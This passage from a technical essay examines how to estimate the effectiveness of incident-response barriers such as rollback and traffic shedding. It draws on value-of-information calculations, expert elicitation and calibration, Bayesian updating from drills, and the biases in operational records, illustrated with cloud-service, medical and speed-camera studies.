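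The number of possible combinations of one or more barriers grows quickly, from 15 with four barriers to 1,023 with ten. *From Inference to Influence* (Vonk, 2026), a thesis on security policy, treats the choice as an optimisation problem in which a program searches for the most effective set of interventions within a budget, using approximate calculations to keep the search fast. During an incident, operators could limit the search to pairs of interventions they have the staff to carry out.

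### Waiting, checking and calling for help

The list of candidates should include actions that don't change the system, such as waiting, running a diagnostic test or calling a specialist. These actions may prevent nothing by themselves, and their value comes from what the operators might do differently afterwards.

Borgonovo and Cillo (2017) note in *Deciding with Thresholds* that importance measures do not show whether an event could change the decision. The value of information, which does show this, is the expected cost of the best action now minus the expected cost if the operators learn something before choosing.

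If the operators can't test whether a shedding command would work, their best choice is a rollback, with an expected loss of 20.9. With a perfect test, they would find that shedding works in 80% of incidents and shed traffic, for a loss of 6 + 12 = 18. They would roll back in the other 20%. The expected loss would then be 0.8 × 18 + 0.2 × 20.9 = 18.6, so the test is worth 2.3 units. A test that is right only 90% of the time is worth 1.8.

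The delay caused by a test also counts against it. If the test takes five minutes and the delay raises the probability of loss by 0.03 whatever the operators do next, it adds 3 units to the expected loss, and they should act at once instead of testing.

This test concerns the next command, not the long-run success rate. If that rate is between 70% and 90%, as assumed earlier, learning it exactly would change the decision 47% of the time but save only 0.3 units on average, because the options are nearly equal.

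Straub and colleagues calculate the same quantity for their three protection systems. Knowing the exact strength of the cheapest system is worth 459,000 euros, because if it proved strong enough, the buyer could save 2 million on the purchase. Knowing the exact strength of the most expensive one is worth nothing, because it would cost 17 million even if it prevented all damage, which is more than the 15.84 million total for the middle system. They also distinguish uncertainty that a decision-maker could reduce from inherent randomness. Knowing the highest future load would be worth 1.88 million euros, but no study can provide it.

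Troubleshooting programs use these calculations to choose the next step. *Integrating Learning from Examples into the Search for Diagnostic Policies* (2011) describes a rule by Heckerman and colleagues for repairing a broken device. The program compares the expected cost of repairing without further observations with that of making exactly one observation and then repairing. If observing first has the lower expected cost, the program makes the observation and repeats the comparison. The rule is fast, but it can overlook two tests that are useful only together. *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting* (2013) points out that a test that involves changing a setting may make earlier observations obsolete. The model therefore needs time-slicing here too.

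Judging afterwards whether the operators were right to wait also takes care, because someone who knows the true fault could call almost any wrong guess a mistake. *Gather or Act?* (2026), which studies incident response under deadlines in industrial systems, gives an example in which a failed network link and a frozen input module look identical because both leave the last reading on the screen. The paper instead proposes simulating the outcome under both faults and weighting the results by how probable each fault was, given what the operators had seen.

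In the same simulation, calling a human operator also produces evidence, because the operator reports the true cause with probability 0.85. However, the follow-up steps used to score a decision do not depend on that report, so the scores probably undervalue calling the operator.

### A program that can decline to act

Dai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*, put these options into an automatic repair program. It chooses between 12 repairs, escalating to a human, waiting for more evidence and doing nothing. It is designed to resolve as many incidents as possible while keeping the rate of false remediation (repairs that fail or make matters worse) below a chosen limit.

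The program scores each repair on three risks: how far its effects would spread, how hard it would be to undo, and how much five separately trained predictors disagree about the outcome. It rejects repairs that exceed the limit on any of these. A success probability alone would miss these differences. Restarting a database and clearing a cache may both work 70% of the time, but the restart affects far more services and is much harder to reverse. The program then picks the remaining repair with the best predicted result and carries it out only if it looks better than escalating.

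In one test case, a network fault cut off the test application's payment service. The standard runbook, a list of repairs for each type of fault, called for restarting a service that stores transaction data, but the restart could have corrupted payments in progress. The program rejected the restart as too hard to undo and drained the connections instead, and the incident was over in 52 seconds.

Dai and colleagues used a benchmark application made of 41 services. They injected 1,664 faults of 11 kinds, such as memory exhaustion and packet loss, each into a single service. They ran each repair in an isolated copy of the system and reset the copy completely before the next one, which produced 8,320 records, or five per fault. They counted a repair as successful if the system's metrics recovered within 60 seconds. The experiment is close to an ideal comparison because it tests several repairs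 on the same incident under the same conditions, which never happens in production.

| Method | Repair success | False remediation | Decisions escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runbook | 0.761 | 0.183 | 0% |
| Full program | 0.786 | 0.112 | 36.5% |
| Program without the risk limits | 0.731 | 0.201 | 3.8% |
| Program with a fixed escalation threshold | 0.779 | 0.124 | 43.8% |

The full program has the highest repair success and the lowest false remediation rate, but the comparison with the runbook favors the program because the runbook never escalates to a human. Incidents that a human resolves after an escalation count as repair successes, and an escalation can't count as a false remediation. If the false remediation rate is a share of all decisions, as in the limit that the program has to respect, then the program's rate of 0.112 becomes 0.176 when counted only over the 63.5% of decisions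 in which it acted. That is barely lower than the runbook's 0.183, so most of the program's improvement in this rate would come from escalating the other 36.5% of decisions.

A second test gives better evidence for the method. Dai and colleagues adjusted the rival learning methods to escalate about 34% of decisions, as the program did. With about the same amount of human help, the program's false remediation rate was 0.114, compared with 0.138 for the best rival.

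The limit did not hold. Dai and colleagues measured 0.112 when they set it at 0.10, and 0.078 when they tightened it to 0.05, with 48.2% of decisions escalated at the tighter setting. They acknowledge that their argument for the limit is not a formal guarantee. The program also escalates less when the engineers on call are busy, and it escalated only 2.8% of decisions at a load of 0.8 on the study's scale. This protects the engineers' attention, but the program acts almost alone during the incidents that keep everyone occupied.

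The program learned from the records of a simulated operator that usually chose a suitable repair but picked one at random a quarter of the time, so the records include many repairs that an experienced engineer would avoid. The operator's choices also depended only on information available to the program. Real engineers react to things that nobody logs, such as a colleague's remark that a fault looks familiar, and they rarely try an unsuitable repair to see what happens. Training on real incident logs would therefore be harder. Dai and colleagues concede that nobody can verify in practice whether the records cover the situations that a deployed program will meet.

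Because the operators were simulated, the experiment also doesn't show how quickly tired engineers respond, how often their repairs work, or whether people who receive a third of all decisions start approving them without looking.

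## Effectiveness estimates from experts and tests

The gateway ranking used invented success rates (0.9 for a rollback, 0.8 for shedding, 0.5 for isolation), and changing one of them by less than one percentage point swapped first and second place. A bank needs better figures, and because serious incidents are rare, it will usually turn first to its engineers' judgment and to tests.

### One question per row

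An analyst with plenty of incident data can fill in a probability table by counting. The estimate for each row is the share of matching incidents that ended in transaction loss. According to *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation* (2025), this method needs a very large dataset because each row must have enough cases.

Without such data, each row becomes a question to experts. If a variable has r states and its direct causes have q₁, …, qₚ states, the experts have to supply

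(r − 1) × q₁ × … × qₚ

probabilities, as Perkusich, Nunes and colleagues (2026) explain in *Semi-Automatic Quantification of Bayesian Networks for Software Decision Support*. The last state in each row needs no question because the row adds up to 1. The gateway's consequence variable has four end states. If its causes are a retry storm with three states (none, local, sustained), regional isolation and rollback, it needs 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 probabilities. Adding traffic shedding as a direct cause makes it 72, and a panel of four experts would then give 288 answers for one variable.

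Hermann and Lampesberger built a tool that generates the questions from the graph and sends each expert only the ones in their area. For example, deployment engineers get the questions about rollback, and reliability engineers get the ones about the queue. Formal interview procedures such as the Delphi method reduce bias in the answers, but *Surjective Independence of Causal Influences for Local Bayesian Network Structures* (2025) points out that they don't reduce the number of questions.

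Other methods need fewer expert judgments and calculate the other probabilities. In the weighted sum algorithm, experts assess only the combinations of causes they can easily imagine and state how much each cause matters, and software fills the remaining rows of the probability table with weighted averages. The ranked nodes method places ordered states such as low, medium and high on a scale from 0 to 1, combines the causes with a weighted formula, and spreads the probability around the result.

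Perkusich and colleagues compared the two in a software organisation that used Bayesian networks to choose product features and screen designs. Both methods gave high ranks to the options the teams had chosen, but their probabilities differed much more than their rankings. In the typical case, the methods disagreed about the probability of some set of outcomes by 30 percentage points for features and 34 for designs, and for one design they disagreed by 89. The gateway's expected costs depend on the probabilities themselves, so the choice of shortcut could change which action ranks first.

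### Combining the answers

Hermann and Lampesberger give two illustrative rounds of expert estimates, with four answers each. In one, the experts estimate the probability that an automatic rollback works after a faulty change at peak load, and answer 0.78, 0.81, 0.79 and 0.84. In the other, they estimate the probability that high latency leads to a sustained retry storm, and answer 0.20, 0.35, 0.62 and 0.78.

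Hermann and Lampesberger read the wide spread as a sign that the second question leaves out a condition. Some experts may be thinking of client programs that wait longer after each failed attempt, and others of programs that don't. If the two low answers assume the first kind and the two high answers the second, the averages are 0.275 and 0.70, and the overall average of 0.49 would be wrong for both. Narrowing the question or adding the clients' retry behaviour to the graph would fix this.

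If the analyst still wants one number, there are several ways to get it from the answers y₁, …, yₙ. The mean is Σyᵢ / n, and the median is the middle value. The prior-weighted average mixes in a starting estimate p₀, which counts as much as k answers:

(p₀k + Σyᵢ) / (k + n).

The consensus model assumes that there is one underlying probability p and that each expert reports it with some error. The answers then follow a beta distribution, which describes quantities between 0 and 1:

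yᵢ ~ Beta(κp, κ(1 − p)).

This distribution has mean p, and a larger κ means the answers lie closer to p. The software computes a posterior distribution for p from all the answers and reports its mean. The table applies the four methods to the retry-storm round, with an invented starting estimate of 0.2 that counts as four answers. For the consensus model, κ is 8, the tool's default, and all values of p start out equally likely.

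| Method | Probability of a sustained retry storm |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.488 |
| Median | 0.485 |
| Prior-weighted average | 0.344 |
| Consensus model | 0.487 |

Three of the methods agree because the answers are spread almost evenly around one half. The starting estimate matters far more than the choice among those three methods.

The consensus model also gives a 95% interval of about 0.33 to 0.65, but this interval does not measure disagreement among the experts. With κ fixed, the answers affect the result only through the sum of their log-odds, ln(y / (1 − y)), so four experts who all answered 0.484 would produce the same interval. To account for disagreement, an analyst has to look at the raw answers, whose standard deviation is 0.26, or lower κ by hand, which Hermann and Lampesberger suggest for questions like this one.

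They also offer a "cautious average", which is the square root of the average of the squared answers. For the retry storm it gives 0.54. It is cautious only when a higher probability is worse. For the probability that a barrier works, it gives an optimistic estimate.

### How accurate experts are

The four rollback answers are close together, and Hermann and Lampesberger treat such an entry as comparatively stable, but it may still be inaccurate. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) examined 40 expert panels on questions with known answers and found that agreement among the experts did not predict how well a panel performed. Experts who agreed with their colleagues about the likely range tended to be more accurate in accurate panels and less accurate in inaccurate ones. Engineers who have all practised rollbacks on the same quiet evenings could easily agree on a wrong estimate of 0.8.

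Cooke's method checks experts by including questions from their field whose answers the analyst already knows. For each quantity, experts give a low value that they think the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a high value that they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding. Over many questions, 5% of the true values should fall below a well-calibrated expert's low value, 5% above the high value, and 45% between the median and each of the two. A statistical test then gives the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly as the expert did.

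*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) covers 49 such studies, with 530 experts and 580 questions. About three-quarters of the experts failed the test at the 5% level. With only ten questions, the test is lenient. An expert whose ranges miss four of the ten true values, two on each side, scores 0.10 and passes.

The test behind this result assumes that the questions are independent, but analysts often ask about the same indicator in several regions or years, so one unusual year can make every answer look wrong. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) shows in simulations that such dependence can lead the test to reject up to 68% of well-calibrated experts, when it should reject 5%. Some of the three-quarters may therefore have failed unfairly.

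Survey evidence also points to overconfidence. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), 1,894 military and civilian security officials judged how likely various statements were to be true. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Two minutes of training reduced the error significantly. The officials answered quickly, and engineers who think carefully about their own system may do better. If the rollback estimate alone were wrong by this much, with a true success rate of 0.57 instead of 0.9, the expected cost of a rollback would rise from 20.9 to 23.9 and shedding would clearly rank first.

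Analysts can recover some accuracy by choosing a better way to combine the answers. In one panel, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200, but the average of the experts' medians was 533. When the analysts instead averaged the experts' whole probability distributions and took the median of the result, they came close to 200. Across all the studies, the typical error from averaging medians was 1.46 times as large as from combining distributions, and 1.65 times as large as from combining them with more weight on experts who had done well on the checkable questions.

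Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, therefore advises against averaging single estimates at all. Hermann and Lampesberger's tool averages them, and none of its averaging rules uses measured accuracy. The advice applies less strongly to questions like the one about rollback. If the true success rate is near 0.8, an estimate cannot be three times too high, as the salmonella figure nearly was, because a probability cannot exceed 1. The advice applies fully to rare outcomes, where one expert may say 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in 100,000. An analyst could follow it by asking each engineer for a range for how many of the next 100 rollbacks commanded at peak load will work.

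### What the experts have seen

Even a well-calibrated engineer can give the wrong figures, because the tool's questions take the form "what is the probability of this, given that". The answers therefore describe what usually accompanies a working barrier, rather than what the barrier causes. In the 1,000 invented incidents used earlier, losses followed 27.1% of rollbacks and 14.8% of the incidents without one, because operators mostly rolled back severe faults. An engineer who remembered those incidents perfectly would report these figures, and rollback would appear harmful in the model. The model should instead use the loss rates if every incident were rolled back (15.5%) or none were (25.0%).

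The wording causes no error if the row already lists every variable that influences both the barrier and the outcome. If the question specified a severe fault, the same engineer would answer 40% with a rollback and 60% without. Errors can arise when a row leaves out such a variable, and the question writers may not know that it exists.

Cooke and colleagues advise describing the experiment that would answer the question if anyone could run it. For a rollback, the analyst could ask the engineer to imagine 100 incidents like the present one, in which a coin toss decides whether the rollback works, and to estimate how many would end in loss when it works and how many when it fails. The coin toss removes the operators' habits from the question, but the engineer's memory of past incidents may still reflect them. Checkable questions will not expose an estimate distorted by those habits unless some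 of their answers come from experiments, because someone may know exactly how many rollbacks ended in loss last year and still misjudge what the rollbacks did.

*Assessing the impact of AI-enabled BIM digital twins on construction risks* (Albtoush, Aldiabat Al-Btoosh and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 600 Jordanian building practitioners, who estimated how likely long delays and cost overruns were with and without a set of new digital tools. The study had no data from before and after adoption, and the respondents could hardly have observed an effect because the tools were barely in use in Jordan. Albtoush and colleagues call the results optimistic upper bounds and note that recruiting through professional networks may have favoured enthusiasts. The large sample does not correct for optimism that the respondents share.

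### Updating from tests

Tests replace opinions about whether a barrier works with counts. The analyst describes the barrier's unknown probability of success with a distribution Beta(a, b), whose mean is a / (a + b). After s successes and f failures in independent trials, the distribution becomes Beta(a + s, b + f), with mean

(a + s) / (a + b + s + f).

The numbers a and b therefore act like counts of successes and failures from earlier trials. The rule Hartsell and colleagues used for their simulated car is the special case where a and b are both 1.

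Expert opinion can supply the starting estimate. If a bank treats the rollback average of 0.805 as equivalent to ten trials, it starts with Beta(8.05, 1.95). After 14 successes in 20 drills, the estimate becomes 22.05 / 30, or 0.735. The weight of ten is a judgment, because expert opinions are not trials. Hermann and Lampesberger make the same point about their prior-weighted average, which has almost the same formula.

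*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) uses a self-taxiing aircraft as an illustrative example. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position from optical sensors. One barrier against running off the side of the runway, perception failover, disengages the network if the aircraft strays too far from the centreline. The barrier fails in 8 of 32 flight tests, which gives a Beta(24, 8) distribution for the probability that it works, with a mean of 0.75.

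After deployment, the operators let the aircraft stray further before the barrier acts, so that it clears the runway sooner. The barrier then fails in 4 of 10 taxi operations. The distribution for its probability of success becomes Beta(30, 12), and the mean falls to 0.714. The probability of a runway overrun rises from 1.60 to 2.39 in 100,000, a risk ratio of 1.49. The overrun stays in the same category of the aviation risk matrix, and Denney and Pai use the ratio to show a gradual loss of safety that the category doesn't reflect.

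Most of this increase comes from a higher estimate of how often the threat, obscured runway markings, occurs. Denney and Pai raise that estimate from 0.05 to 0.0667, which multiplies the risk on this path by 1.33. The barrier's higher failure rate multiplies it by only 1.14.

The two updates also treat the ten operations differently. The barrier update treats all ten as demands on the barrier, which worked in six. The threat update treats the markings as obscured in only four, and the barrier is needed only when they are obscured. If there were four demands, the barrier failed every time, its mean falls to 24 / 36 = 0.667, and the risk on this path rises by a factor of 1.78. If there were ten, the markings were obscured every time and the factor is 2.18. An operation that did not need the barrier should not count as a success, because that makes the barrier look more effective.

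The 32 flight tests took place before the operators relaxed the barrier. They outnumber the ten newer operations by three to one and keep the estimate near 0.75, whereas the newer operations alone give 0.60. Ten operations are too few to show whether the barrier has become less effective, since one that still worked 75% of the time would have a 22% chance of failing at least four times in ten.

### Tests and real demands

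Denney and Pai assume that the tests represent actual operations. Scheduled tests have one clear advantage over incident records, because their timing does not depend on the severity of a fault. But scheduling also favors easy conditions, since staff may know the date, have the right people on shift and have checked the equipment beforehand. Hermann and Lampesberger note that rollback, shedding and isolation face different limits under high transaction rates than in tests or idle operation. Testing barriers one at a time also does not show whether they fail together.

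Combining data from tests and unplanned demands can hide a difference in their failure rates. INL, the Idaho National Laboratory, estimated that emergency diesel generators at one group of US nuclear plants fail to do their job with a probability of 0.044. The estimate draws on 50 failures in 181 unplanned demands and 682 scheduled tests, so about four-fifths of the occasions were tests. If 27 of the failures had happened in tests and 23 in unplanned demands, the failure rates would be 4.0% and 12.7%, and the combined rate of 5.8% would be less than half the rate in unplanned demands. INL later examined, using data from 1998 to 2012, whether its figures for all demands differed from those for unplanned demands alone.

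An analyst can give tests less weight instead of discarding them. If rollback worked in 48 of 50 drills but in only 3 of 6 real incidents, pooling the drills and incidents equally gives an estimate of 51 / 56, or 0.91. Counting each drill as a tenth of a real incident gives (4.8 + 3) / (5 + 6), or 0.71. The two estimates lead to different rankings of the interventions, and six incidents are too few to show which weight is right.

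Even a perfect drill measures only how often a barrier works. Its result could replace the invented 0.9 probability that rollback works, but not the probabilities of loss with and without a working rollback (0.18 and 0.27), because no bank runs drills that lose customers' payments.

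## Why operational records mislead about effectiveness

A bank that wants to know how often a rollback prevents lost payments has to look at real incidents. Its incident log records which barriers the operators used and how each incident ended, but staff keep the log to restore the service and explain the outage afterwards, not to compare barriers. The resulting errors can make a useful barrier look harmful or a useless one look good. A larger log doesn't fix most of these errors, because new incidents enter it in the same way as the old ones.

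### Barriers used in the worst cases

In the 1,000 invented incidents from earlier, losses followed 103 of the 380 rollbacks and 92 of the 620 incidents without one. Rollback looked harmful until the analyst separated severe faults from minor ones. If nobody recorded severity, the analyst has only these four numbers and can't tell whether rollback helps or harms. Had operators rolled back every fault, the 103 losses would still have occurred, and the other 620 incidents could have produced anywhere from 0 to 620 more, for a total between 103 and 723. Likewise, a ban on rollbacks would have led to between 92 and 472 losses. The true totals, 155 if operators always roll back and 250 if they never do, fall inside these ranges, but so do totals that would make rollback very harmful.

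Adjusting for a rough measure of severity removes only part of the error. Suppose the log contains the alarm from the earlier example, which goes off for 90% of severe faults and 20% of minor ones, but operators judge severity from information that nobody records. An analyst who adjusts for the alarm gets a loss probability of 21.3% with a rollback and 17.1% without. Rollback still looks harmful, though less so than in the raw records (27.1% against 14.8%). If an estimate keeps moving in one direction as the analyst adds better measures of severity, unmeasured severity is probably still distorting it.

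Adjustment would work if the log contained every direct cause of the decision, but people often act on information that the log omits. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) gives the example of a hockey player who knows he is injured when he decides whether to shoot. The injury also affects whether the shot scores, but a coach who studies the recordings does not know about it. Similarly, an engineer at the console can have information that affects both the decision and the outcome but is missing from the log an analyst reads a year later.

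Selection can also make an intervention look more effective than it is. Earlier observational studies consistently favoured taking patients with cardiac arrest to specialised centres, but in a randomised trial, 258 patients died within 30 days in each group. The *Young ERC Resuscitation Science Masterclass Journal Club article*, a review of that trial, suggests that in the earlier studies, ambulance crews may have taken patients with better chances to the centres and taken those who seemed beyond help elsewhere.

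Cloud records may have a similar problem. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan et al., 2025) examines incidents at Microsoft between 2020 and 2024. Engineers resolved incidents faster when they had a troubleshooting guide, and Chen and colleagues conclude that guides speed up recovery. That may well be true, but teams tend to write guides for problems they have seen before, which are probably quicker to fix even without a guide.

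### Successes that leave no record

When a release check stops a faulty change, it produces a failed build, not an incident report. Suppose 1,000 faults meet a barrier that stops 900 of them, and another 200 occur where the barrier is missing.

| | Barrier present | Barrier missing |
|---|---|---|
| Faults | 1,000 | 200 |
| Faults that become incidents | 100 | 120 |
| Faults that never reach the log | 900 | 80 |

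The log contains 220 incidents. The barrier was present in 100 of them and failed each time. Yet a fault becomes an incident 10% of the time with the barrier and 60% of the time without it, so the barrier removes five-sixths of the risk. This reduction cannot be calculated from the log, which omits faults that did not become incidents. If only 125 faults had met the barrier and 100 had become incidents, the log would be identical, but the barrier would have raised the risk from 60% to 80%.

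Levitt and Porter (2001), in *Sample Selection In The Estimation Of Air Bag And Seat Belt Effectiveness*, addressed the same gap in road safety data, which covered only fatal crashes. A driver alone in a car that hits a tree appears in such data only if the crash kills them, whether or not they wore a seat belt. After correcting for the missing crashes, Levitt and Porter found seat belts more effective, and air bags less effective, than earlier studies had.

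Chen and colleagues' Microsoft study included only incidents that engineers had already mitigated or resolved, and sorted the serious ones by what had ended them. Rollback accounts for 15.2%, and all of these rollbacks worked, because the study excluded ongoing incidents. If a rollback failed and adding servers then solved the problem, the incident was probably counted under added servers. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that Microsoft's automated tools fix some incidents before they affect customers, so their sample may not represent other services.

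If a barrier always fails or always works in the log, an analyst should ask which cases staff write down. The 15.2% is the share of serious incidents that engineers end with a rollback, so a bank could not use it as a success rate.

### Triggers that leave nothing to compare

Automation seems to solve the problem of unrecorded reasons because the software contains the rule for acting. If a program rolls back whenever more than 5% of requests fail, the error rate is the only direct cause of a rollback. The log contains the error rate, so adjusting for it should be enough.

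Adjusting for the error rate does not fix the comparison. Estimating what a rollback does at an error rate of 8% requires the share of incidents at 8% that end in loss without a rollback, and the records contain no incidents at 8% without one. The records lack overlap, meaning comparable situations both with and without the action.

An analyst can estimate what would have happened without a rollback only by extrapolating from the incidents below the limit. Suppose those incidents ended in loss 2% of the time at an error rate of 1%, 4% at a rate of 2%, 6% at 3% and 8% at 4%. At an error rate of 8%, where the program always rolled back, 14% ended in loss. If the straight line continued, 16% would have ended in loss without a rollback, so rolling back prevented 2 losses per 100 incidents. If retries increase sharply above the limit and raise the figure to 40%, it prevented 26. If the line levels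 off at 10%, the rollback caused 4 extra losses. The log fits all three cases equally well. Statistical software will still produce an estimate, often with a narrow interval, because the calculation assumes that the straight line continues. Counting the incidents with and without a rollback in each band of error rates reveals the problem, since one of the two counts is always zero.

Fixed rules are common in cloud operations. One provider uses automation for nearly 80% of its incidents, according to *Enhancing Network Failure Mitigation with Performance-Aware Ranking* (2023). *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual practice as taking a fixed action once a severe symptom appears. The paper's system, Narya, predicts failures and experiments with different responses. Microsoft reports that Narya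 reduced interruptions to customers' virtual machines by 26% compared with the fixed strategy. Part of that gain probably comes from acting earlier, so the figure does not measure the value of the experiments alone. But records from the fixed strategy could not have shown which alternative was better.

*Deoxys* (2024) describes another Microsoft system, which learns which response to recommend from past records, without experiments. This can work better if engineers responded to similar failures in different ways, because the system could learn very little about the alternatives from a log produced by one strict rule.

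Rules that people follow can also remove the overlap between treated and untreated cases. *Controlling time-related biases in ECPR observational studies* (Soumagnac, Fanet and colleagues, 2026) discusses ECPR, in which a machine takes over circulation for patients whose hearts do not restart. Doctors often stop conventional resuscitation after 20 to 30 minutes, but in three ECPR trials the median patient had been under resuscitation for 58 to 74 minutes. By then, few conventionally treated patients remain for comparison, and statistical matching cannot make up for the missing ones.

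### Short incidents and slow actions

Chen and colleagues found that 19.7% of the serious incidents recovered by themselves. If such incidents end quickly, operators have no time to start a slow action. Suppose there are 1,000 incidents and rollback has no effect. Half of the incidents clear up within five minutes, and 2% of these end in loss. The other half last longer, and 30% of those end in loss. Operators need ten minutes to start a rollback, which they manage in 400 of the long incidents. In the log, 30% of incidents with a rollback end in loss, compared with 6.7% of those without one, so rollback appears to more than quadruple the risk even though it has no effect.

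Medical researchers call this resuscitation time bias, and the debate about adrenaline for cardiac arrest shows how large it can be. *Effects of epinephrine administration in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Hayakawa, Gando and colleagues, 2013) analysed 633 arrests in Sapporo, Japan. Ambulance crews tried to give adrenaline (also called epinephrine) to all of these patients. The patients who went without it were those whose veins the crew could not reach before the heart restarted or the ambulance arrived at the hospital. Among patients whose hearts restarted before arrival, this took an average of 11.9 minutes without the drug and 19.6 minutes with it.

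| Share of patients alive after 30 days | With adrenaline | Without adrenaline |
|---|---|---|
| Sapporo, all 633 patients | 17% | 24% |
| Sapporo, 282 patients matched on length of resuscitation and other factors | 16% | 13% |
| Randomised trial of over 8,000 patients | 3.2% | 2.4% |

Matching patients on the length of resuscitation reversed which group survived more often, although chance could easily explain the remaining difference. The correction is imperfect because adrenaline is meant to restart the heart, which ends resuscitation, so the length of resuscitation is partly an effect of the drug. Survival among patients without adrenaline also fell from 24% to 13% after matching, probably because those who recovered quickly had no match in the other group and were left out.

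The last row comes from PARAMEDIC2, a trial that *A Narrative Review of Drug Therapy in Adult and Pediatric Cardiac Arrest* summarises. It found a small improvement in survival, with an odds ratio of 1.39 and a 95% confidence interval from 1.06 to 1.82, but no significant difference in how many patients recovered with good brain function. The Sapporo patients all had witnessed arrests of cardiac origin, which helps explain their much higher survival, so only the direction of the effect is comparable, and the raw Sapporo records showed the opposite direction.

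In *Adrenaline and return of spontaneous circulation during in-hospital cardiac arrest*, Norvik, Unneland and colleagues (2025) got opposite results from the same 73 arrests at a Norwegian hospital, depending on how they classified treatment. When they labelled each arrest as treated or untreated, patients appeared to do better without adrenaline. When they counted the drug as active only from 45 to 85 seconds after the injection, hearts restarted at about five times the usual rate in that window. They chose this window because it fitted best among 171 candidates, which probably inflates the result. Longer windows of 60 and 90 seconds gave rates 3.7 and 2.6 times the usual one, which still point towards a benefit.

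A slow action can also look more effective than it is. Suppose regional isolation takes 15 minutes to complete and has no effect, and operators order it in 500 of 1,000 incidents. In both halves, 20% of incidents lose transactions during the first 15 minutes, and 10% of the rest do so later. In 100 of the incidents where operators order isolation, the loss occurs before isolation is complete, so the log lists them as incidents without isolation. Of the 400 in which isolation was completed, 40 (10%) end in loss. The other 600 log entries include 240 losses (40%). Isolation therefore appears to cut the loss rate by three-quarters, although the true rate is 28% whether or not operators order it.

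This error is usually called immortal time bias, because a case has to survive the waiting period to count as treated. Soumagnac and colleagues give setup times of 12 to 20 minutes for the circulation machine. They note that observational studies of it face both timing errors at once, one making the treatment look better than it is and the other making it look worse.

In the gateway example, the difference disappears if an analyst regroups the incidents by whether operators ordered isolation, regardless of whether they completed it. A strange relationship between delay and outcome is another warning. The review *Association Between Epinephrine Administration Timing and Outcomes in Adult Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* mentions a study in which hearts were more likely to restart the longer crews waited to give adrenaline, and attributes this to immortal time bias.

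### Improvement after a peak

Operators usually act after an unusually bad spell, when things tend to improve anyway because of regression to the mean. If 100 identical services each average two incidents per quarter, and only chance decides how many any one of them has, about 14 will have four or more in a given quarter, with an average of 4.5. If the bank installs a new barrier on those 14 and it does nothing, they will still average about 2 the next quarter, and the report to management will show a reduction of about 56%.

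Britain's speed cameras are a well-documented example. To qualify for a camera, a site needed a minimum number of recent collisions and casualties, so a road that had been unlucky for three years was more likely to get one. Evaluators later often included some of those same years in their "before" period. *The effectiveness of speed cameras*, a review by the RAC Foundation, a British transport research charity, reports how far fatal and serious collisions fell at 216 urban sites, calculated in two ways.

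| Type of camera | Fall after allowing for the general trend | Fall after also allowing for regression to the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 38.9% | 23.5% |
| Mobile | 51.6% | 17.6% |

For the second calculation, the evaluators used ordinary roads with the same speed limits to estimate how many collisions each site would normally have. The RAC Foundation argues that this probably overcorrects for regression to the mean, because police and engineers picked sites with a history of speed-related collisions, where the normal rate was probably higher than on ordinary roads. It judges that cameras reduced the number of people killed or seriously injured by 35 to 40% at fixed urban sites and 15 to 30% at mobile ones.

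Looking further back than the "before" period can reveal the problem. For sites in several police areas, the RAC Foundation also had counts of deaths and serious injuries, or of the collisions that caused them, for the three years before that period. The total rose from 757 in those earlier years to 910 in the "before" period, although the national trend implied a fall to about 681. Counts that rise sharply just before an intervention would probably have fallen without it.

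Newcastle University's *Road Safety Enforcement review* (2025) allowed for both trend and regression to the mean and still found that mobile cameras in North Yorkshire and York had reduced casualties by 36% since 2013.

Payment queues, like collision counts, can fall from a peak without any intervention, and they do so faster. When an operator sheds traffic at the worst minute of a spike, the queue often shrinks, but in some cases it would have shrunk anyway.

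### Several actions at once

Engineers rarely try one action at a time during an outage. Suppose operators both rolled back and shed traffic in 50 incidents, 10% of which ended in loss, and did neither in 10 incidents, 40% of which ended in loss. The rollback, the shedding, or both may have reduced losses. Cross-tabulating the two actions shows that their effects cannot be separated using this log, because it has no incidents in which operators took only one of them.

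*Causal Software Engineering* gives an invented example of the same problem. A team releases a new retry policy, latency falls within the hour, and the monitoring dashboard shows the release as the cause. But in that same hour, another service added servers and traffic shifted away from an overloaded region. When the team repeats the release without the extra servers, latency gets worse and an incident follows.

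Logs often have only one field for the fix, which hides overlapping fixes. *Failures and Fixes* (2020), a study of how engineers respond to software incidents, lists five kinds of mitigation and notes that responders can combine them. In one incident, temporary fixes brought the service back online, but it remained slow and unreliable for about another hour, until responders finished the mitigation. If the log had only one field for the fix, someone would have to choose which of the two steps to credit.

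In another case in the same study, a responder abandoned a rollback because bad data left in a cache made the old version look faulty too. An analyst could count this as a failed rollback or as no rollback. If the log contains five other rollbacks, three of them successful, counting this one as a failure lowers the success rate from 60% to 50%.

### A system that keeps changing

After a serious incident, a competent team repairs whatever went wrong, so the next incident happens in a changed system. Suppose rollback worked in 5 of 10 incidents, the team then rebuilt the rollback tooling, and it worked in 9 of the next 10. Across all 20 incidents, the success rate is 70%, which was not accurate before or after the rebuild. An operator who relies on that figure today will underrate rollback. Splitting the records at each major change shows whether the estimate has moved, but leaves fewer incidents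 in each part.

The amount of use also changes. Microsoft's generative AI services had nearly ten times as many incidents after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 as in the GPT-3.5 period. If engineers had introduced a barrier that spring that prevented half of all incidents, the count would still have risen about fivefold, and a before-and-after comparison would have made the barrier look ineffective.

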